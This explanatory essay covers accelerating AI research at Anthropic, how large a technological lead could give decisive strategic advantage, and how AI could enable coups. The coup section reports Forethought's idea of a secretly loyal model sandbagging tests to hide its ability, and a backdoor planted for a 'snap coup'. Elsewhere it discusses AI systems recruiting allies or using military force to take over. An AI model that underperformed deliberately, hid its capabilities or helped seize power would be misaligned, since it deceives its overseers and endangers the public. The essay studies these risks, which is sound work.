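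Some of the acceleration shows up only in models the public can't use. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times with an earlier public model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Still, the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

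METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. If that is right, AI alone accounts for a multiplier of about 1.7. Better models could increase the part due to AI, so the cause matters for predicting future gaps, though it doesn't change the size of today's.

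The estimate could be too high. Anthropic's index covers only tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been slower on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Outsiders can't check much of the analysis, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about some points.

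### Why a fourfold productivity gain is not a multiplier of four

Employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, according to gentic.news. In October, users of the company's best internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If progress had sped up twelvefold, Anthropic would have made a year of ordinary progress every month, but it took about six months.

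Part of the difference probably comes from the surveys. The October figures came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR's previous research also found that people have trouble estimating such gains.

Even an accurate productivity figure would overstate the multiplier, because research moves at the speed of its slowest steps. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, expresses this. If AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

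$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Suppose AI helps with half the work. A fourfold gain on that half makes the whole job 1.6 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain makes it 1.85 times as fast. No gain on that half alone could more than double the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this problem at Anthropic, where people's ability to review code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

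Progress also doesn't increase in proportion to output. A researcher who can run five analyses instead of one may spend the extra four on questions that weren't worth a person's time before. Each improvement to an algorithm can be harder to find than the last, and testing improvements on large models takes computing power as well as labour.

Anthropic's figure for research that Claude "leads" is a share of the work, so it isn't a multiplier either. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, it did at least large parts of the task under close direction. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

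According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic calculated the share from about 15,000 tasks, which it compiled from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped into a tree with 542 nodes. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and separate Claude models assigned the level of automation, so Anthropic's models were rating their own contribution. The rise from February is too large for modest rating errors to explain, but the figure doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still save little time if researchers were mostly waiting for something else.

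The remaining human work may not stay slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model-building into research and engineering, which includes writing code and running the training. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than the human researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with about 50% for the Claude models of 2025. METR's interviewees said that progress still came mainly from people working with AI, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon matter more.

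### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, the multiplier could keep rising without any more staff or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this feedback would have to be for that to happen.

Their calculation follows one extra ECI point around the loop. The point raises research productivity by some fraction $\varepsilon$. Historically, research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of capability requires) have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that a 1% rise in effort eventually yields about a 1% rise in efficiency. Data on past models suggest that a proportional gain of $\varepsilon$ in efficiency adds about $6.5\varepsilon$ ECI points. The acceleration sustains itself if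 one point leads to more than one further point:

$$1\times\varepsilon\times 6.5>1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon>0.15.$$

Each ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff at face value and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives $4^{1/16}\approx1.09$, or about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the actual gain was probably below 9%.

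On the same assumptions, staff would have needed a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points. The twelvefold gain they reported in October doesn't show that they reached this, because it came from a stronger model than Opus 4.8 and so covers more than those 16 points. It also measures people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

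A private lead can grow without self-sustaining acceleration. Companies keep adding researchers and chips, and a multiplier of 2 nearly doubles the gap during a given delay even if the feedback alone would die out. Self-sustaining acceleration matters because it could make the gap grow much more without a longer delay.

Computing power is the most likely limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside final training runs. If AI agents suggest ten times as many experiments but the company has chips for only twice as many, most will be delayed. Cunningham and colleagues say earlier attempts to measure how well extra labour can make up for scarce experimental computing were inconclusive. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast, however good the AI that rewrites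 it.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in its economic model if automation spreads through research tasks quickly enough. Nobody has measured the speed of that spread for long.

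The acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these areas in the near term than in broad capabilities that depend on judgement or messy real-world data. A developer might then get far ahead of the public in hacking while its lead in persuasion or strategic planning barely changed.

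### Whether rivals speed up too

A developer gets less of an advantage from faster research if it sells the models that speed it up. Anthropic's competitors can buy its public models, although its terms and safeguards may limit what they do with them. Any exclusive speed-up therefore comes from the difference between Anthropic's internal models and its public ones. According to METR, there was such a difference in late 2026. Model 2 had finished training in July and was still private more than three months later, when the report came out on 5 November.

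Whether the leader pulls away from everyone else, as Stix and colleagues feared, depends on when rivals get the same speed-up. Take a rival that is three months behind when the leader's multiplier goes from 1 to 3:

- If the rival's multiplier rises to 3 on the same day, the gap stays at three months of ordinary progress. The rival can now make that much progress in one month, so its lag falls from three months to one.
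- If the rival speeds up only when its own models reach the level that triggered the leader's acceleration, it stays three calendar months behind and the gap grows to nine months of ordinary progress.
- If the rival never speeds up, the gap grows by two months of ordinary progress every month.

Little public evidence distinguishes these cases, because METR's report covers only Anthropic. OpenAI clearly uses AI heavily in its research too. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But this measures computing use, and OpenAI's progress could have increased by much less. No comparable investigation has covered Google or the Chinese developers.

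Up to June 2026, leads among released models were short, so no company had gained a lasting lead on that measure. McCandlish's reason for the redactions suggests that Anthropic thinks it knows something its rivals don't know but could copy if they found out. If so, rivals could catch up quickly after a leak or an independent discovery.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or states could become large differences in power during an acceleration. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely such an acceleration was. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, still calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise".

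### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described this mechanism in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025. A company called OpenBrain uses its best models to speed up its own research and releases weaker versions to the public later. Each internal model helps build the next one sooner, so the public versions fall further behind in capability. In the story, OpenBrain's models double the pace of its algorithmic progress before the end of 2026 and triple it in January 2027.

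Real progress has been close enough to the *AI 2027* scenario for people to argue about which is ahead. thezvi judges the twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. He notes that it also exceeded the forecast of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

But the two multipliers measure different things. *AI 2027* counts only algorithmic progress (better methods), while METR's figure also includes the gains from larger training runs. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite allow a rough conversion. In an ordinary year, algorithmic efficiency triples and training compute grows about 4.5-fold. If training compute kept growing at that rate, an overall speed-up of 1.9 would require algorithmic progress to go about three times as fast as usual. Anthropic would then have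 reached that pace in October 2026, before OpenBrain reaches it in the scenario, in January 2027. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, algorithmic progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast, and Anthropic would be behind the scenario.

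## How large a lead would give a state or company a decisive advantage

A developer's lead might grow so large that nobody could resist whoever controlled the models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, which a project has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project can have such an advantage and choose not to use it. The definition requires much more than commercial success or victory in one war, so a company could lead the AI market for years without coming close to meeting it.

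### Bostrom's argument from the speed of takeoff

Bostrom argues that the lead needed depends on the speed of takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human intelligence to AI that far exceeds it. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly complete it before any other project starts its own. If it lasts years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, possibly without any of them getting far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. At speeds in between, either could happen.

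To estimate how far apart two projects are likely to be, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. His figures are approximate:

| Technology | Leader's head start |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | 4 months |
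| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical. A project with such a lead would therefore gain a decisive advantage if takeoff took a week, but not if it took a decade.

A rival can also start its own takeoff and still be too late, as KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, notes in her summary of the argument. Suppose capability doubles every $\tau$ weeks and the rival follows the same path $\ell$ weeks behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

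$$2^{\ell/\tau}.$$

An eight-week lead gives a state or company 256 times its rival's capability if capability doubles every week, but only 11% more if it doubles every year.

Followers usually benefit from copying the leader. Bostrom compares them to cyclists riding in another's slipstream, who lose its shelter if they fall too far back. A rival with much weaker technology might be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it learned of them. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors.

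Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more sceptical in his section of the same post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. A small group that does keep one will normally do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered unlikely.

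The larger the project, the smaller the jump it needs. A project that spends $1 billion needs a 10,000-fold gain to do the equivalent of $10 trillion of work, while a company that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain. One commenter objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano replied that theft works only if the project is better at it than everyone else. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal theirs.

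### Kokotajlo's reply and his retraction

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a gradual takeoff could also give one project a decisive advantage. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

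He drew his evidence from military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times as fast. AI companies could build such a lead by keeping their discoveries secret while investors funded them. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own.

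The historical claim is hard to test because no army has fought an enemy from 30 years earlier. A modern force sent back in time would soon run out of fuel and spare parts that nobody yet made. Kokotajlo's scenario also contains an arithmetic error. He equates a six-month lead during takeoff with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is five to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were 60 times as fast.

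Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake. By January 2021 he had written in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that "My original argument was wrong", because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 50 a year, the rival is two years behind. If general progress then becomes ten times as fast and the company has 120 secret ideas, the rival needs less than three months to catch up.

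The consequences are easier to see in symbols. Let $H$ be the leader's stock of secret ideas, $r$ the number a rival would find in an ordinary year, and $k$ the factor by which progress speeds up. The rival is $H/(rk)$ years behind. On Kokotajlo's historical rule, a decisive lead is $30/k$ years. The leader therefore needs

$$\frac{H}{rk}\ge\frac{30}{k},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{H}{r}\ge 30.$$

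However fast progress becomes, the leader has to keep 30 years' worth of ordinary discoveries to itself. The developer set its lead over the public, discussed in the previous section, by choosing when to release its models, but a rival that builds its own models doesn't have to wait for a release.

Kokotajlo still thought one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did enough of the research, and guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant work would probably suffice. If takeoff covers a century of ordinary progress, that share would give the company about 30 years' worth of secrets, which fits the formula. He quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power, unlike a company, could pull ahead and win a war easily. By then much of their disagreement was about whether a company could gain control of such a power from within.

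### What else has to be true

Even a very large technological lead gives its holder power only under certain conditions. *counter considerations on ai arms races* makes a similar point about the claim that the United States must beat China to advanced AI, which combines several assumptions that need separate arguments. For a lead to become decisive, four things must be true:

- The lead covers capabilities that matter for power.
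- The holder can turn those capabilities into power before the lag closes.
- Rivals can't respond in time.
- The holder is willing to act.

A model's general score is a poor guide to whether it has the capabilities that would give a state or company a decisive advantage. OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model could be a year ahead of public models at proving theorems without giving the company any new means of coercing a government. An overwhelming advantage in one important field, such as hacking, could be more dangerous than a modest advantage in everything. People in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review call the first kind of advantage "tall" and the second "broad".

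The time it takes to turn a capability into power varies widely by field. An attacker can use a new software exploit within hours. Even if an AI system designs a new weapon in an afternoon, deploying it usually takes years because it needs testing, factories and trained crews. Faster research shortens design much more than it shortens factory construction.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for anyone who wants to dominate the world. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could help a state find submarines and mobile missile launchers and aim its own missiles more precisely. A state that could destroy every rival's arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return would have a decisive strategic advantage. But Pimpale's argument requires the state to deploy the new systems at scale, which would give rivals time to notice.

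The two researchers whom Rodriguez interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast doubt that any state could be confident enough to attempt a first strike or a malware attack, because it could not rehearse either against the real target. They think the most plausible method is a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, since some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Even a strike that was 95% effective would risk retaliation. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it would destroy all of them only about 0.6% of the time, and an average of five would survive.

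A state or company with a large lead might not try to use it to gain dominance, because the attempt could end in disaster. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter suggested that the United States would have rejected a gamble with a 50% chance of world dominance and a 50% chance of its own destruction. An AI system that cared only about the expected outcome might accept it. Bostrom likewise thought a superintelligent system would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. Forecasts about an AI that acts on its own goals may therefore not apply to a president or chief executive who uses AI, even one with the same lead.

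### The American nuclear monopoly

In "The Free World Must Prevail", from *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Nuclear weapons did not give the United States control of the world, though it was the only country to have them from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. That was the second-longest lead in Bostrom's table, after the one in multiple-warhead missiles.

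Some prominent Americans wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* recounts how the mathematician John von Neumann urged an early attack on the Soviet Union because he believed war was inevitable once the Soviets had nuclear weapons. The government did not follow this advice. Within a few years the Soviet Union could retaliate, which made preventive war unrealistic.

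It is less clear whether the United States could have dominated the world if it had tried. A commenter on KatjaGrace's post thought it might have, by destroying Soviet cities with its few early bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, had good air defences, and might have responded to the bombing by occupying the rest of Europe. On that view, four years was too short for the United States to turn the new technology into enough power to dominate the world, even if it had been willing.

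The American nuclear monopoly doesn't prove that a four-year lead in AI would be harmless. American leaders held back, and the early arsenal may have been too small to be decisive anyway, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more. Every bomb also needed fissile material, whereas a state could copy a finished AI model onto thousands of computers in a day. But a rival that stole the model's weights could copy them just as easily.

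The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires is the example most favourable to a small, technologically superior force. In both cases, a few hundred Spaniards defeated states with millions of subjects. The obvious objection, raised in the same discussion, is that European diseases and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could also recruit human allies. His reply is reasonable, but the outcome would then depend on political divisions among the people under attack, which no measurement of technology can predict.

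A state or company also has to know that it is ahead, or it can't plan around its lead. In 1961 the United States had about 40 operational ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four, according to an intelligence estimate cited in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). American experts had feared that their country was behind and had called for a rapid missile programme to catch up. An AI lead could be harder to see, because analysts can photograph missile sites from above but can't learn a secret model's test scores that way.

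### Sabotage by rivals

A rival can stop someone from using a new capability without matching it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a competitor approaching AI dominance would try to disable the project. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks that disrupt training, and bomb data centres as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that expects sabotage may decide not to bid for dominance.

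In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would help Iraq build nuclear weapons, which is a precedent for attacking a project before it succeeds. The reactor was a single building in a known place, but an AI developer can keep copies of its model in several data centres, so an attack that delays the next model may leave the current one intact.

Sabotage also depends on knowing when to act. A state that waits for proof that its rival's internal model is dangerous may wait too long, but if it acts on a rumour, it could start a war over a model no better than its own. Secrecy about internal models makes both mistakes more likely. Secrecy also lengthens a rival's response time, because the rival takes longer to notice the new capability.

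The threat of sabotage is more credible between nuclear powers than between a state and a small company. A government that fears one of its own companies can send officials to take over the company's computers, which is much quicker than building a competing model. The company's lead would help only if it could influence or control that government first.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing its economy until it outstrips the rest of the world. In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher on Forethought's work on coups, examined whether one country could do this with advanced AI. Its growth would have to keep accelerating as AI and robots built more AI and robots.

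The calculation is the same as for a rival in takeoff. If two economies follow the same path a year apart, the leader is ahead by whatever factor it grew in the past year. Suppose they start out equal:

| Growth of both economies | Leader's size relative to the follower |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.03 times |
| Doubles every year | 2 times |
| Doubles every three months | 16 times |
| Doubles every month | 4,096 times |

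A leader that starts with a quarter of world output and a one-year lead over everyone else would pass half of world output if its economy more than tripled within a year. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* thought an advanced AI system with roughly half of world output could probably take over the world by direct military force. He proposed this as an upper limit on the advantage needed, since persuasion or manipulation might work with much less.

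No economy has come close to tripling in a year. The METR investigation found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far short of doubling the output of power stations and factories every few months. A country that relied on growth would also become visibly richer and stronger while still vulnerable. Its rivals could refuse to sell it raw materials, copy its methods or attack its data centres. The lead has to last throughout this period, so outgrowing the world requires a much longer lead than a surprise cyberattack does.

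### A condition in three times

Start three clocks on the day the holder first has a capability. Let $T_{\text{convert}}$ be the time it needs to turn the capability into lasting power, $T_{\text{lag}}$ the time until a rival has the same capability, and $T_{\text{respond}}$ the time until rivals have noticed it and protected themselves by any means. A willing holder with a relevant capability has a decisive advantage if

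$$T_{\text{convert}}<T_{\text{lag}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\text{convert}}<T_{\text{respond}}.$$

What matters is how long a rival will take to match the leader's current models, which nobody can measure until the rival has caught up. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months in the past. That suggests how long an American lead might last, but a rival can shorten the lead by speeding up its own work or stealing the model.

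Suppose the lag is seven months, and an American cyber campaign would take two weeks while its targets would need three months to secure their systems. The campaign would succeed. If the plan instead required three years to build new weapons, it would fail even if nobody responded, because the lead would run out first. Doubling the lag to 14 months would change neither result.

Some protections are in place before a rival gets a new AI model. A submarine already at sea can deter an attack on its owner even if its crew doesn't know about the model. A government may also keep vital systems off the internet or store paper copies of important records. These defenses need almost no time to respond, so an attacker gains nothing from being quick.

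The advantage must also be lasting. An attack might paralyse a rival for only a week, then leave it angry and fully armed. Another participant in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter said that if the United States had launched a nuclear attack in the 1940s, it would have found world domination very hard to keep.

### A measured case in software repair

Researchers have measured some of these times for web browsers, but nobody has measured them for a struggle between states. Browser makers and attackers work on the same flaws, and both now have capable AI models. The stakes are far smaller than world domination, so the case illustrates how the condition works but doesn't show that anyone is near the threshold.

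Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, then wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mozilla had to set other work aside to make the repairs.

Some of Mozilla's earlier work also helped. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the AI models tried and failed to get past some of the browser's layered defences. Mozilla had previously changed Firefox's design to block a whole class of attacks instead of fixing flaws one at a time, which can protect users from flaws that nobody has found yet.

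Attackers without access to Mythos Preview did not have to wait long for a similar model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, people could run the model on their own computers from about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one test of exploit development, and Mythos Preview in 56.

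The head start was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but it did not make Firefox safe. GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to produce the working attacks that Epoch AI reported in October. The Russian article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model needed 12 to 48 hours each time and that the six releases it broke into dated from 17 September to 26 October. The attacks also relied on a flaw that nobody had made public, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

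Mozilla's response time includes the wait between publishing a fix and shipping the update. If that wait were ten days, an attacker who took 48 hours to write an exploit would have eight days to use it before the update shipped. People who installed the update late would be exposed for longer. Better models could also make attackers faster. In one Anthropic test, Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had written eight after roughly 12 hours.

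The attacker in this case doesn't need a better model than the defender. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and Mozilla had access to a model at least as good. The attacker's advantage comes from needing only one working exploit, while Mozilla has to test a fix and get it to all its users. A defender with a better model can therefore still be attacked before its users are protected. In *a year to fix security*, jyn also considers deploying fixes the hard part, since AI models can already find and write them faster than people can.

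Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to reproduce the attack on Google's Chrome browser with the same model and failed, though a stronger model might succeed. Anyone with $1,000 and two days could have broken into the other browser.

### Why no single number of months will do

Published estimates of a decisive lead range from weeks to years. In Bostrom's fast takeoff scenario, a lead of a few weeks might be enough. Kokotajlo gave a range of four months to three years. The US nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months and did not bring domination. These figures rest on different assumptions about the speed of progress, the rivals and the ways of gaining power, so averaging them would be meaningless.

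The same lag can be trivial or overwhelming depending only on how fast AI is progressing, as the eight-week example shows. An estimate of the decisive lead that was right in 2026 could be wrong a year later if AI research accelerated. It might be too high or too low, because faster AI could shorten the time needed to build weapons, find software flaws or repair them, and nobody knows which would shorten most.

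How large a lead must be to be decisive depends as much on the rival as on the technology. Six months might be enough against a small state with poorly protected networks and no nuclear weapons, while six years might not be enough against a nuclear power with submarines at sea. Bostrom's definition requires the holder to be able to overcome every rival, so the lead must be large enough to overcome the best-protected one.

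Defenders can also move the threshold. If Mozilla shipped each fix within a few hours of publishing it, an attacker who needed at least 12 hours would be too late, even with the same model. Google could lose its current safety margin without changing anything, as soon as someone released a model that could break into Chrome.

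## How large a lead a group would need to seize power within a state

A group that wants to take over its own country needs a much smaller lead than one that wants to dominate the world. It has to defeat its domestic opponents but can mostly ignore other states' armies and nuclear weapons, unless a foreign government intervenes. The force can be tiny. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Such plotters only have to keep the rest of the army from intervening, not defeat it.

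In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most support whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore try to make their success look certain, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals are with them. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough, even if the other soldiers prefer the old government, because they don't know that their colleagues agree.

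An elected leader can also take power gradually, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check him. Davidson calls this an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the clearest example. He considers mature democracies fairly safe from military coups but less safe from executive ones.

Taking power at home is harder in some ways. The plotters depend on subordinates who can see what they are doing, and they have to run the country afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after widespread dissatisfaction. To govern without people's cooperation, a ruler would need AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers. That AI would have to be much more capable than AI that could only plan the takeover well.

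### The exclusive-access argument

Forethought's argument that exclusive access could lead to a coup has five steps:

1. AI will become better than top human experts at the work that helps people take power.
2. Only a few organisations, perhaps only one, will have the best AI.
3. The leaders of those organisations, or of their government, will be able to use versions that almost nobody else can.
4. Their opponents will have weaker AI and may not know how good the leaders' AI is.
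5. The leaders will be able to turn this advantage into control of the state.

The argument is about AI far more capable than the models of 2026. Forethought estimates that if AI systems matched the human brain's efficiency, the largest company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies at once by 2030. A system that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do a month of human thinking in a day.

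Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall because training costs are rising, the first company to automate its research might gain a large lead, and a government might merge the companies' projects. But it acknowledges contrary evidence that the most expensive models to train came from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty since. Leads among released models have also been short, so the prediction of one dominant developer depends on a future acceleration or a government decision to merge projects.

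Company leaders have a new model from the start, but so far many of their employees have had it too. Forethought describes two ways access could narrow. A company might restrict its most dangerous capabilities even internally, while its chief executive demands an exemption on grounds such as productivity. Or AI systems might replace the researchers, who would then no longer need access. A head of government starts with no model. He could demand one on national security grounds or put a loyalist in charge of a centralised project, but Davidson points out that this would mean intervening substantially in how companies develop AI. The US executive order of June 2026 gives early access to government agencies, not to the president alone.

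A model is harder to keep secret when many people work on it. Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI have told Axios about unreleased models, so an executive who wants to hide a much better one has to worry about leaks from his own staff. Automating their work would leave fewer people who could report him. Forethought adds that a model secretly loyal to its developer's leaders could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

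A head of government is better placed than a chief executive to turn AI capability into power, because he already commands soldiers, prosecutors and officials and can present each move as a legitimate use of his office. Weapons manufacturers have long supplied armies, but Davidson knows of none that used its products to stage a coup. He suggests this is because they needed soldiers to operate the weapons and had competitors. Autonomous weapons designed by a single company's AI would remove both obstacles.

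Davidson is unsure how much exclusive access would achieve on its own. Asked on AXRP whether a head of state could use it to stage a coup, he said this was "a lot less clear" than the route through loyal AI systems. A president with an army of robots that obeyed him personally may gain little from better advice, because the plan would already be obvious.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system subverts all existing political and military authority. The plotter need not be a leader. In the paper's example, an engineer inserts a backdoor into the system. If AI were that powerful, a lead of days might be enough. But this depends on the system being able to overcome every institution before anyone could disconnect it or refuse its orders.

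### Hacking and weapons

Cyber offence fits Singh's account of coups well, because plotters could use it to control what soldiers believe. Forethought imagines officers hacking an AI adviser that most of the army relies on and making it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Earlier plotters used radio stations the same way. In a more extreme scenario, the plotters take control of the army's robots. Today's armies have too few autonomous weapons for that, though they are already vulnerable to cyberattacks.

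Defenders may get the best hacking models first, as Mozilla did when it used Mythos Preview to fix security flaws in Firefox. Early access helps against a coup only if the early users include the people who run military communications, broadcasters and electoral systems. It doesn't help if the plotter is one of those users or the person who chooses them.

A small group could also try to build its own weapons. Raising a private army now takes many people and a long time, so the state would notice and stop it. Forethought argues that AI could design the weapons, and robots could make them, leaving no human workers to report the project. A head of state could disguise it as ordinary procurement. Forethought considers a secret military project riskier and less plausible for a chief executive than first building a large civilian industry and later converting it to make weapons. Either way, a lead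 of a few months in weapons design would be of little use unless factories could build the weapons in that time.

### What researchers have measured about persuasion

Persuasion could help plotters win an election, recruit accomplices or calm the public. In four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people try to persuade nearly 7,000 participants by text. Three of the experiments tested political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and AI moved them further than every group of people did:

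| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured real donations to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person out of a possible £1, and professional canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence.

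The AI's main strength was quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

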